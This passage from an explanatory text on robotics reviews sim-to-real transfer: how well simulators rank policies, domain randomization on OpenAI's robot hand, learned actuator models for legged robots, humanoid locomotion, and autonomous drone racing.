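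Independent tests have been less favorable. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five policies in three existing simulators and on a real arm, using 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts. The average Spearman correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly when the wording of the instructions changed, but had no correlation with it when lighting and image quality changed.

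REALM's advantage may come partly from how its simulated arm moves. In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) replayed recorded movements of a real arm and adjusted 14 friction and inertia settings until the simulated arm followed nearly the same paths. Across nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated rollouts, they found a strong correlation. In the later comparison, a little extra training in REALM raised its Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875.

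Sample size limits most of these comparisons. NVIDIA gives the example of a policy that succeeds in 90% of 70 rollouts, for which the 95% confidence interval runs from 80.5 to 95.9%. Two good policies could easily swap ranks by chance. Researchers therefore often report the mean maximum rank violation, which weights each reversal by the real performance gap between the two policies. It takes the largest gap among the reversals involving each policy, then averages these gaps across all policies. In the invented example, the strict simulator reverses only A and C, which are 20 points apart, so the result is (20 + 0 + 20 + 0)/4, or 10 points. For the forgiving simulator, it is 40.

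### When the ranking holds but the scores do not

In several recent studies, simulators ranked policies correctly or nearly correctly, but the scores had large errors. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies in nine combinations of scene and task. The simulator ranked the better policy first in eight of them, although its success rates were off by an average of 31 percentage points. In a dish-stacking task in *SimFoundry* (2026), two policies that always succeeded in reality succeeded in only 34% and 64% of simulated attempts, so the simulator showed a difference between them that did not appear in the real trials.

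Some of the worst errors involve precise movements or soft objects. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real success fell from 0.96 on general tasks to 0.74 when three precision tasks were added. One policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts but never in simulation. These correlations are for a single policy across tasks, so they show how well simulation predicts which tasks are hard, not which policy is better. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.237 between a standard simulator and reality for policies that threaded a rope.

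Small physical details can matter as much as sliding did. In Hickok's tests, a desktop arm had to put objects in a plastic bin without moving the bin. With a single object, one policy succeeded in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones, probably mainly because the real bin was much lighter than the simulated one and the arm easily knocked it out of place. Across all five policies and 45 object layouts, 57 attempts succeeded in simulation but failed in reality, while 10 did the reverse.

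A few paired trials can help correct such errors. According to *Physical AI*, engineers can run the same policy in simulation and in the real world, estimate the simulator's bias, and use that estimate to adjust the results of many more simulated trials. They must recheck the estimate whenever the policy or the conditions change. In Hickok's test, a correction based on the policy with the smallest error would have left the result for the policy with the largest error 22 points too high.

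## A robot hand trained in randomized simulations

Switching off sliding in Habitat removed one flaw, but only after someone had found it. Domain randomization trains the policy across many versions of a simulator without correcting the simulator's errors, so a trick that works in only a few versions earns little reward on average. OpenAI made the method famous in 2018 and 2019 with a robot hand that learned to turn a block and then a Rubik's cube.

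### Noise in an early robot simulator

The idea goes back to evolutionary robotics, in which an algorithm breeds controllers by copying and mutating the ones that score best. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much random error a simulator should contain in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995). Their robot was the Khepera, a two-wheeled cylinder less than six centimeters across with eight infrared sensors. They built a simulator from measurements of the robot and evolved small neural networks in it to either avoid obstacles or drive toward a lamp.

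For each task they did five runs without noise, five with about as much noise as they had measured on the robot, and five with twice as much. They then loaded the resulting networks onto the Khepera and rated, out of 10, how closely its behavior matched the simulation. The average ratings were:

| Simulated noise | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
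| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

One controller that evolved in a simulation without noise turned exactly 90 degrees every time and so circled the room forever. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it drifted off this route, and it hit objects because its network was blind on one side. Too much noise in simulation caused a different failure. One light-seeking controller drove forward only when random error pushed the readings of two sensors over a threshold at the same time. The real robot was less noisy, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall behind it.

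The researchers rated five controllers at a time by their own impressions, so the two failures are probably better evidence than the average ratings. Jakobi and colleagues had also hoped that extra noise would mask the simulator's other errors, but their evidence for this was inconclusive. Two years later, Jakobi proposed simulating only the features that a task needs and masking the rest with noise.

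### Training across many simulators

The noise in the Khepera's simulator changed from moment to moment. Domain randomization also varies properties that stay fixed during a rollout, such as an object's mass. Its objective is the expected return over a distribution of simulators:

J_DR(π) = E[ J_ξ(π) ], with ξ drawn from p

Here ξ is one complete list of simulator settings, such as friction, mass and delay, p is the distribution the engineers choose for them, and J_ξ(π) is the policy's expected return under those settings. The training program draws a new ξ for each rollout and does not give it to the policy. Nothing in the formula refers to the real world, so the engineers have to hope that the real machine will behave enough like some of the simulators.

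A wide distribution makes the policy more tolerant but also more cautious. Suppose a robot has to carry a cup one meter on a flat tray. The cup slides if the tray's acceleration exceeds μg, the friction coefficient times the acceleration of gravity. If the robot speeds up over the first half of the distance d and brakes over the second half, both at acceleration a, the trip takes

t = 2√(d/a)

If training covers values of μ from 0.4 to 0.5, the fastest policy that never loses the cup accelerates at 0.4g and takes 1.0 second. If training covers 0.1 to 0.8, the policy can accelerate at only 0.1g and takes 2.0 seconds. On a real tray with a μ of 0.3, the first policy drops the cup and the second delivers it. If μ is 0.45, both deliver it, but the second takes twice as long.

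That assumes a drop is penalized far more than a slow trip. Because the objective is an average, training may also produce a policy that drops some cups if slippery trays are rare in the distribution. A policy with memory can instead start gently and accelerate harder as long as the cup stays put, though this may not remove all the caution. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a study of legged robots, found that a wide randomization range still made a policy conservative when it estimated physical conditions as the robot moved.

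### Letting the ranges grow

OpenAI used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a humanlike robot hand with 20 joints that the policy can move. In the 2018 task, the hand had to turn a block to one random orientation after another, to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets. After OpenAI had spent months manually tuning the randomization, the policy averaged 18.8 targets per trial on the real hand.

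A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, ran the same policy again, and it averaged 4.0. They presume that changes to their setup were responsible. The hand-tuned ranges had apparently suited one state of one machine. Their replacement, automatic domain randomization, chooses the ranges during training:

1. Start with a single simulator whose settings come from measurements of the real hand, so that every range has zero width.
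2. Draw a simulator from the current ranges, then pick one setting at random and move it to the lower or upper end of its range.
3. Run the policy there and record how many targets it reaches.
4. When enough results have accumulated for that end of the range, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move the end outward by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move the end inward.
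5. Repeat, while also training the policy on simulators drawn from anywhere in the current ranges.

Suppose the range for friction runs from 0.8 to 1.2. If the policy does well in simulators with friction at 1.2, the upper end might rise to 1.25, and if it does badly, the upper end might fall to 1.15. The policy therefore always trains near the limit of its ability. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges, the policies learned more slowly, and wider ranges took longer.

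They measured the breadth of the ranges by the average logarithm of their widths:

H = (1/d) Σ ln(φ_high − φ_low)

Here d is the number of settings, and φ_low and φ_high are the ends of each range. An increase of 0.69 in H means a typical range has doubled in width.

The researchers trained two policies on the block task, one with the manually set ranges from 2018 and the other with automatically set ranges. Both trained for about 14 days with the same network and computing power. In simulation, the manual policy averaged 42.5 targets and the automatic one 40.5. On the real hand, the manual policy averaged 2.7 and the automatic one 13.3. Another policy, trained for much longer with automatic ranges, averaged 32.0 on the real hand. Each real-hand average comes from only ten trials, but the difference between the two matched policies is several times their standard errors.

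The network that estimated the cube's position and orientation from three camera images also needed randomization, because it was trained entirely on computer-generated images. Without varied lighting, colors and camera angles, its average orientation error was 4 degrees on simulated images but 129 degrees on real ones, and the latter is about as bad as random guessing. With randomization, the error was 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

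### The Rubik's cube trials

A Rubik's cube is much harder to simulate than a block. Akkaya and colleagues modeled it as 26 rigid pieces with 66 degrees of freedom in total. In early tests, the simulated cube jammed too easily because its pieces were perfectly square, so the researchers beveled the edges, as on a real cube. They calibrated the cube's physics only roughly and relied on randomization to make up for the remaining inaccuracy. By the end of training, the simulated cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimeters and its mass from 36 to 158 grams. Simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 meters per second squared, compared with a real value of about 9.8.

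The policy trained for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. It accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

In the physical test, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it by a fixed sequence of moves. This is about as hard as solving it, and it made it easier to set up each trial correctly. The full scramble took 43 steps, 26 of them quarter turns of a face and 17 of them flips that brought a new face to the top. The half scramble took 22 steps, including 15 quarter turns. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one step. Each row below summarizes ten trials:

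| Training | Source of face angles | Average steps | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months (best policy) | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic ranges, months (best policy) | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

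Only the first two rows compare manual and automatic ranges fairly, because the later policies had far more computing power as well as wider ranges. The two-week policies differ by only two steps, so the block task is stronger evidence that the automatic method itself helps. The 20% for the full scramble is two successes in ten, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 56%. But this test was close to the hardest possible, since almost every scrambled cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns.

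### A memory that adjusts to the machine

The policy is a recurrent network, so the contents of its memory keep changing after training, even though its weights do not. Akkaya and colleagues suspected that the policy had been trained into using this memory to learn the physics of whichever hand and cube it was controlling. The simulators vary so much that no single way of moving works well in all of them, and a network of limited size cannot store a separate solution for each.

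They tested this in 10,000 simulated trials of repeated cube flips. The first flip took longest, and the average time per flip then fell by about 1.6 seconds to roughly 4 seconds. When they erased the policy's memory after the tenth flip, the next flip slowed down and later ones sped up again. Changing the simulated physics partway through also temporarily slowed the policy and made it fail more often. When they disabled a random joint, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell, though the policy never did as well as with a working hand.

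Some of the initial slowness came from the cube's random starting position in each trial, rather than from a lack of memory. Erasing the memory later, when the cube was already well placed, caused a smaller delay.

The researchers also trained a second network to predict physical properties from the policy's memory. At the start of a rollout, its predictions of whether the cube was larger or smaller than average were no better than chance, but after a few seconds they were right more than 80% of the time. Its accuracy for the cube's mass reached only 50 to 60%, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly. Among the block policies, those trained with wider ranges of randomization held more information about size in memory. Accuracy rose from 68% for the narrowest ranges to 83% for the widest, although the policies with wider ranges had also trained longer.

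All these measurements come from simulation, so they show adaptation to simulated hands and only suggest that it also happened on the real one. The evidence from the real hand consists of informal observations that nobody counted. The hand still managed several turns and flips while it wore a rubber glove, when some of its fingers were tied together, and when someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe. It also seemed to drop the cube more often early in a trial, which would make sense if the memory did not yet hold enough information.

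### The solver, the sensors and the dispute

A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, computed the moves that would solve the puzzle, and the policy received them one at a time as targets. The only face the policy had to turn was the top one, because the sequence brought each face to the top first.

The hand depended on a lot of equipment. A motion-capture system tracked lights on its fingertips. In most tests, a modified commercial cube measured the angles of its faces with built-in sensors and transmitted them over Bluetooth. In the camera-only tests, each center sticker on the cube had a corner cut out so that the vision network could estimate how far each face had turned. The hand never completed the full scramble in the camera-only tests.

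In October 2019, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publicly criticized OpenAI's presentation of the work. He objected that the word "solving" suggested that a neural network had learned to solve the puzzle, and that readers could easily miss the role of the sensors and the low success rate on hard scrambles. The paper discloses all of this and describes the problem as one of sensing and control, but its title is still easy to misunderstand, so the criticism is fair. It does not affect the main result for sim-to-real transfer, that a policy with no physical training could handle a complicated object for dozens of steps.

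### Simulated touch and calibrated motors

OpenAI's policy received no touch data. A more recent approach is to simulate touch and the motors in more detail and randomize what remains uncertain. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, did this for a five-fingered hand with 12 motors and 120 pressure sensors on each fingertip.

Computing how soft rubber deforms would be too slow for reinforcement learning. The simulator instead finds the point on the object nearest to each sensor and checks whether the sensor has passed through the surface. If it has, the simulator treats the rubber as a spring:

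f = k × d

Here d is the penetration depth and k is the stiffness. The policy receives only the total force and the force-weighted average contact position from each fingertip. Both are also easy to compute from the real sensors.

The policy had learned from joint torques, but the real hand measures only the electric current in its motors. The researchers pressed on each fingertip with varying force, in simulation and in reality, and found that contact force was proportional to torque in the simulator and to current on the real hand. They could therefore divide each quantity by its maximum to get a number from 0 to 1, and use the two numbers interchangeably. For example, a current at 40% of its maximum could replace a torque at 40% of its maximum.

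They also added two motor defects to the simulator. Slack in the gears means that a motor produces no torque until the difference between the target angle and the actual angle passes a small threshold. Torque also falls as speed rises:

τ_max = τ₀ (1 − |speed| / top speed)

A motor at half its top speed can deliver at most half of τ₀, its torque at standstill. The training program drew new values for the slack, the torque limits and the motors' efficiency at the start of every episode.

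The first task was to hold objects with a commanded grip strength. Policies that learn to pick up objects from a table often exploit unrealistic friction, for example by holding an object in a precarious two-finger pinch. The researchers instead dropped objects into the simulated hand's open palm, which favored grasps that wrapped around them. The trained policy also held irregular objects that were not used in training, and its contact force rose roughly in proportion to the commanded strength.

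In the second task, the hand had to turn a cube repeatedly by 90 degrees about one axis. In ten real trials, it averaged 25.1 consecutive turns, with a range of 8 to 55, and kept hold of the cube for 84 seconds. A policy without touch sensing averaged 1.1 turns. A motion sensor inside the cube reported its orientation, and a policy without that information averaged 11.2 turns. Replacing a continuous six-number code for orientation with a standard four-number code, which has two versions of every orientation, cut the average to 2.9.

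These results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because turning a cube about one axis is simpler than moving a block to any orientation. They show that touch can make a large difference on a real hand, and that a policy can control grip force without training on a physical hand. In a later version of the study, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that most robots in practical use still have simple two-jaw grippers rather than dexterous hands, and call reliable manipulation within the hand an open problem.

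The simulated fingertips also leave out sideways forces, which a finger must detect to feel an object start to slip. They register only how hard the object presses. Randomization cannot fill this gap, because a wider range of stiffness would give the policy harder and softer fingertips that still could not detect a sideways pull.

### Effects that no setting can produce

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, put this limit in mathematical form. Changing a simulator's settings has the same effect as leaving them alone and adding some extra torque at each joint. Let F_DR be the set of all the patterns of extra torque that the available settings can produce. The real robot also differs from the original simulator by some pattern of torque, τ_gap. Training covers the real robot only if

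τ_gap ∈ F_DR

In many real joints, for example, friction is highest just as the joint starts to move and then drops, which is known as the Stribeck effect. Suppose the resistance is 1.0 newton-meter at very low speed and 0.6 at moderate speed, but the simulator computes friction as a constant times speed. Simulated friction then rises with speed whatever constant the training program draws, so even a thousand times as many simulators would not include a joint that sticks and then suddenly gives way.

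Automatic randomization has the same limit because, as *Physical AI* points out, it adjusts only the settings that engineers selected. OpenAI's team ran into this limit with the hand's fingers. On the real hand, as on a human one, the two outer joints of a finger share a tendon, and the joint nearer the palm bends first. The team's 2018 simulator moved both joints by roughly the same amount. The team had to add a new tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers before calibrating them, and performance improved significantly.

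A sufficiently tolerant policy can still succeed on a machine outside the training set, so the condition above is stricter than necessary. But training on simulators close to reality doesn't guarantee that a policy will be safe. *SPiDR* (2025), a paper on safety in sim-to-real transfer, constructs an example in which every simulator can be arbitrarily close to reality, yet the policy with the best average return breaks a safety limit in the real environment, whatever distribution of simulators it trained on.

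One partial remedy is to add disturbances that do not come from the simulator's equations. Cha and colleagues use a small neural network, with new random weights in every episode, to turn the robot's current state into extra torques. Akkaya and colleagues also used random networks to stand in for physics that their simulator lacked. Such networks can produce many patterns that ordinary settings cannot, including friction that decreases as speed increases. They are less suited to effects that build up over time, such as wear and heating, which Aljalbout and colleagues list among the effects that simulators usually omit. If engineers have recordings from the real machine, they can instead train a residual model to reproduce the missing effect.

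## Walking robots and racing drones that transfer from simulation

ANYmal is a four-legged robot whose motors are very hard to simulate. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, recorded those motors for less than four minutes and trained a small network to reproduce their behavior in a simulator. The real robot walked and ran with policies trained using this network, but fell before completing a single step with policies trained using an idealized motor model. Walking and drone racing have since provided the strongest evidence that a policy can get almost all its experience from a simulator and still work well in the physical world.

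### A network in place of the motor

Each of ANYmal's 12 joints has a motor that moves the leg through a spring. The policy outputs a target joint angle, which the joint's electronics convert into a torque. The torque that reaches the leg also depends on communication delays, friction, the stretch of the spring and internal states that no sensor measures. An earlier hand-written model of such a joint had nearly a hundred parameters.

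Hwangbo and colleagues used data instead. They made the robot's feet trace waves of different sizes and speeds, disturbed the robot by hand, and recorded every joint 400 times a second, which gave them more than a million samples. Their actuator network then learned to predict the torque:

τ = f(e₀, e₁, e₂, v₀, v₁, v₂)

Here e is the difference between the requested and actual angles, and v is the joint's speed. The subscripts mark the present moment and the moments 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. This short history lets the network infer what the hidden parts of the joint are doing. The joint's maximum torque is 40 newton-meters. On recordings of the robot walking under its trained policies, the network's average error was 0.97 newton-meters, compared with 5.74 for a model of an ideal motor, which delivers any torque instantly.

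The rest of the simulator used ordinary rigid-body physics. The design drawings left out cables and electronics, so the estimated inertia of the robot's parts could be wrong by about 20%. The team therefore trained on 30 versions of the robot with different masses and dimensions. Training took at most 11 hours on one desktop computer.

The fastest policy ran at 1.58 meters per second in simulation and 1.5 on the robot, whose previous record was 1.2. Another policy learned to get up after a fall. The team placed the robot in nine positions, one of them almost upside down, and it righted itself every time.

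To test the actuator network's contribution, the team repeated the training with the ideal motor and with a hand-written model they had tuned for more than a week. With both, the real robot's legs shook violently and it fell at once, probably because the models got the delays wrong. The learned model did not have to be perfect, since policies trained with it kept working for more than three months, during which the robot gained about two kilograms of equipment and a joint with a spring three times as stiff.

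To use the method, engineers must be able to measure each joint's torque. The method also assumes that the joints are independent, which may not be true of hydraulic joints that share a pressure supply.

### A teacher that knows the terrain

Those tests took place on flat laboratory floors. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) took ANYmal outdoors with a policy that used only sensors for the joints and the body's motion, without a camera. They kept the learned motor model, but reinforcement learning alone did not teach this policy to walk on rough ground in a reasonable time.

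They therefore trained a teacher first. A simulator can give a policy information that no real robot has, and the teacher received the exact height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, the contact forces and any outside push. It learned quickly. A student network then learned to act like the teacher using only a record of its own recent motion, by minimizing

L = (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²

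Here ā is the teacher's action and a is the student's. The teacher also compresses its terrain information into a list of numbers, l̄, which the student estimates as l. During this stage the student controls the simulated robot, and the teacher supplies the correct action for each situation the student encounters. If the teacher controlled the robot, the student would see few stumbles and might not learn to recover from them.

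The training program also adjusted the terrain as the policy improved, favoring ground that it could cross 50 to 90% of the time. All of the simulated ground was rigid, but the real robot walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water. On mud it averaged 0.34 meters per second, compared with 0.20 under an advanced conventional controller. With the conventional controller, the robot often fell in the forest and a person had to set it upright. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that explore underground spaces, the policy controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure.

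Surprisingly, practice on rigid ground was enough. One reason may be that a foot caught in a bush disturbs the leg's motion much as a foot caught on a step does, so the same reaction helps in both cases. The policy learned this reaction without anyone programming it. The left front foot normally rose at most 12.9 centimeters, but after it hit a 16.8-centimeter step, it rose as high as 22.5 centimeters.

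A robot without a camera has to find obstacles by touching them, so it walks cautiously. Lee and colleagues warn that it will walk off a cliff if told to. *SleepWalking* (2026), a later study of walking without cameras, notes that the two-stage training takes extra work and may limit the student to information and behaviors that the teacher already represents.

### Adapting from half a second of motion

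OpenAI's robot hand seemed to learn about its cube through its general-purpose memory. In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network for this kind of learning. They used the A1, a relatively cheap four-legged robot that weighs 12 kilograms, and did not calibrate the simulator to it.

In simulation, one network compresses 17 facts about the robot and its surroundings, e, into eight numbers, z. These facts include the payload, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. The policy receives z along with the current state x and its previous action:

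z = μ(e)

a = π(x, a_prev, z)

Both networks learn together by reinforcement learning, so z comes to describe how the robot should change its movements. The real robot has no access to e. A third network, φ, therefore learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

ẑ = φ(recent states, recent actions)

This is possible because the same command moves a joint differently when the robot carries a load or its foot slips. The estimate changes about ten times a second, while the policy acts 100 times a second.

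Kumar and colleagues compared several versions in simulated conditions somewhat more extreme than those in training:

| Policy | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Receives the true z | 76.2% |
| Estimates z from recent motion | 73.5% |
| Trained without z to cope with all conditions | 62.4% |
| Estimates the physical quantities themselves | 56.5% |
| Trained with z, but with adaptation switched off | 52.1% |

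The 11-point lead over the policy trained without z is the fairest measure of what adaptation adds, since the policy in the last row had learned to depend on z. Estimating friction, mass and the rest directly worked less well. Different combinations of them can produce the same motion, as with the block that may be heavy or rough, and the policy needs only the information that determines how it should respond.

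The team wrapped the physical robot's feet in plastic and had it walk across a plastic sheet covered in oil, which it crossed in 90% of its runs. In one run they examined closely, the estimate shifted when the feet began to slip and stayed shifted after the robot had recovered a regular gait, so the policy continued to adjust for the slippery floor. The robot also walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing, and it got down a flight of steps on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts, although its training had included no stairs. Some of the failures were caused by sudden drops and by rocks that blocked several legs at once.

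### Humanoids since 2025

Humanoids have less room for error because they balance on two feet, but companies have adopted much the same approach for them. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, published by the robot maker Figure in March 2025, claims that the company's policies "transfer zero-shot to real hardware without additional tuning". Figure credits domain randomization and high-frequency torque feedback on the robot. This feedback may reduce the need for an accurate motor model, because it corrects torque errors in the real joints instead of teaching the simulator to reproduce them. In September 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that basically every humanoid maker used reinforcement learning in simulation to teach its robots to walk.

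Policies trained in simulation have worked on the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. In motion tracking, a policy has to reproduce a reference movement, such as a recorded dance, without falling. *Humanoid-GPT* (2026) reports that a G1 performed four dances it had not trained on about as accurately as in simulation. The G1 in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) also ran its simulation-trained policy without further training, and it kept or recovered its balance when researchers pushed and dragged it. It could squat on a soft mattress but would have needed special training to walk there steadily. Kumar and colleagues' four-legged robot had crossed a memory-foam mattress in every trial.

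Accurate tracking does not help if the reference movement ignores an obstacle. In *OneSteer* (2026), a G1 that only followed its reference knocked a low bar off its supports with its head and tripped over a 12-centimeter hurdle. With the same policy steered using data from its laser scanner, the robot ducked under the bar and stepped over the hurdle.

A robot's estimate of its own position and motion can drift during a long performance. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026), which describes a dance lasting several minutes, notes that independent random errors at each step do not reproduce this drift. The robot's developers therefore trained it with simulated errors that persist from one step to the next. *Zero-HLM* (2026) describes a humanoid that learned to handle objects as well as walk from simulated training alone.

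### Swift and 50 seconds of real flight

Drift is a larger problem for a racing drone, which can reach a gate before it has corrected a bad estimate of its position. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) dealt with both drift and errors in the simulated physics by adding residual models to the simulator. The drone, Swift, had to fly three laps of a 75-meter course with seven gates. It carried a camera, a motion sensor and a computer, and received no outside help during a race.

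One system estimated the drone's position and speed from the sensors. The policy, a network with two layers of 128 units, turned that estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. The team first trained the policy for 100 million steps in simulation, which took 50 minutes on a workstation. They then flew the drone on the real course for about 50 seconds while an external motion-capture system measured its exact movements.

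A residual model learns the difference between such measurements and the simulator's predictions:

real next state = simulator prediction + learned correction

or, in symbols,

s′ = f_sim(s, a) + g(s, a)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and g is the correction. Swift's residual model corrects the drone's acceleration. For each simulated moment, it finds the five most similar moments in the real recordings and uses their errors to estimate the correction. Small acceleration errors matter in a race. If the simulator overestimated the acceleration in a turn by 2 meters per second squared for one second, the drone would end up a meter from its predicted position.

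The position estimates needed a different correction because their errors varied from one flight to the next. Kaufmann and colleagues used Gaussian processes, the type of statistical model used in the cart-pole algorithm, to generate many plausible patterns of drift. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps with both corrections. A second round of real flights and training changed its simulated lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, so the first round had probably corrected most of the errors that mattered.

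#### Races against three champions

Three human champions practiced on the course for a week and then raced against Swift with drones of the same weight, shape and power. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its best time was half a second faster than the best human time. Of its ten losses, four followed collisions with the opponent, four followed collisions with a gate, and in the other two it was slower than the human pilot.

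Swift had two advantages over the human pilots. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and it had a motion sensor, while the pilots could not feel their drones move. The pilots had the advantage of cameras that refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

#### Training without the corrections

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested, in simulation, what happens without the real data. They compared Swift with a policy trained in the uncorrected simulator, a policy trained with domain randomization, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. With simple physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position, all four finished the course, and the conventional controller was fastest. When the test included either realistic aerodynamics or realistic errors in the position estimate, only Swift could complete a lap.

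This comparison favors Swift, because the errors in the test came from the residual model Swift had trained with. When the team also gave that model to the other methods, all of them completed more of the course, but only Swift finished reliably. The real races are better evidence that the corrected simulator was good enough, although they do not isolate how much the corrections contributed.

The team also knew more about the machine than it learned from those 50 seconds. Its original simulator already included aerodynamic forces fitted to real flights on the same course, the battery's changing voltage, and a model of the flight electronics that predicted motor commands to within 1%.

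### Racing without motion capture

In April 2025 a competition in Abu Dhabi removed one of Swift's advantages. The organizers supplied the drones, allowed a single camera and a motion sensor, and banned external tracking even for practice. A team from Delft University of Technology won, and *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes its system. The drone flew two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds and reached 28 meters per second, or about 100 kilometers per hour. It then beat three human champions in a knockout contest, though neither drone in the final has a recorded finishing time.

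The policy has three layers of 64 units and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. It trained with wide domain randomization and no residual model. Its success on a real course shows that the randomized policy in Kaufmann and colleagues' simulated test did not fail because of a general limit of randomization. In Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, the Delft professor Guido de Croon explains that the policy trained in a stripped-down physics simulator with no simulated vision. During training, the policy received the drone's position and speed directly. On the real drone, a separate system estimated them from the camera and motion sensor.

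That division made the simulator simpler, but it also meant that the simulator did not accurately model errors in the position estimate, an important cause of crashes. The team ran each policy 100 times in simulation. The average times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were less useful because of the missing errors. One policy crashed in two of its seven real flights when hard turns overloaded the accelerometer. The team then made the system use predicted accelerations whenever the accelerometer's readings became implausible, and the next three flights succeeded. In ten other flights, loose camera cables corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images, and two of those flights ended in crashes.

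The team still needed some real data. After a crash or repair, the camera often pointed in a slightly different direction, so they flew a lap with one of their safer policies. A Bayesian optimization program then adjusted the assumed camera angles until the predicted outlines of the gates matched those in the recorded images.

Not every team did as well under these rules. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes an entry built around path planning that reached 43 kilometers per hour in the main event. Another project, *On Your Own* (2025), gives some idea of how much motion capture helps. Its drone outperformed professional pilots in a hall with a motion-capture system for tuning, but was only competitive with a champion in a hall without one.

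#### The 2026 rematch

A human pilot, MinChan Kim, won the next contest in Abu Dhabi, in January 2026, beating a drone from the team TII Racing in a best-of-nine final. A TII Racing drone set the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.03 seconds, according to the organizers' press release, ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). The final was tied at four wins each when the autonomous drone hit a gate in the last race and could not recover, according to Khaleej Times' Arabic report *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره*.

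Kim had also crashed during the contest, but he was able to fly on. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, called this the main difference between him and the autonomous system. She said that unfamiliar lighting and turbulence from nearby drones could also disrupt the system. Swift had similar limits in 2023. It had not been trained to recover from a crash, and its vision system relied on the course looking as it had in training.

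Racing alongside other drones remains a serious difficulty. During a four-drone race in 2025, the Delft drone flew into a slower one because it could not detect other aircraft. In one four-drone race in 2026, two drones hit gates almost immediately, another spiraled off course, and only one finished cleanly. A policy trained on a course without other drones gets no experience of such encounters, however accurate the simulated flight is.

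### Why simulation was enough

The reasons for these successes are hard to separate because most teams used different robots and several techniques at once. *Bridging the Reality Gap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by comparing techniques such as randomization, simulated delays and motion history on a single humanoid. Still, some features of walking and racing make a simulator's remaining errors easier to tolerate.

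A walking robot or racing drone keeps much the same body from one run to the next. Engineers can weigh its parts, record how its motors behave and use the results for months, whereas an object that a robot picks up may be new every time. ANYmal and Swift needed only minutes or seconds of recordings to correct the largest errors in simulation. ASAP, a humanoid system discussed in *Stubborn* (2026), also uses real data to improve the simulator before further training. Such data are not always necessary, because the policy that Kumar and colleagues trained could adapt to an uncalibrated robot as it walked.

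Fast feedback helps too. At 28 meters per second, the Delft drone travels less than six centimeters between motor commands, so the policy can start correcting a small error in the predicted motion almost at once. It can correct the error only if the sensors detect it, which explains why bad position estimates caused crashes that the simulator had not predicted.

Walking and flying also involve simpler contact than most work with the hands. A drone normally touches nothing in flight. A walking robot touches the ground mainly with its feet, and it can often recover if a foot slips or lands a few centimeters off. Hammering a nail leaves less room for error, because the result depends on friction in the grip and on where and how hard the hammer lands.

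## Robot arms taught from simulation and human video

Handling a tool is hard to simulate because the tool moves during contact. A hammer twists and shifts in the hand with every blow, whereas a floor stays still when a robot steps on it. Recordings of robots handling real objects are therefore valuable, but they are scarce. Understanding AI reported in September 2026 that the largest openly available collection of robot demonstrations, ABC-130K, contained only 3,500 hours. One person working full time could record that much in under two years.

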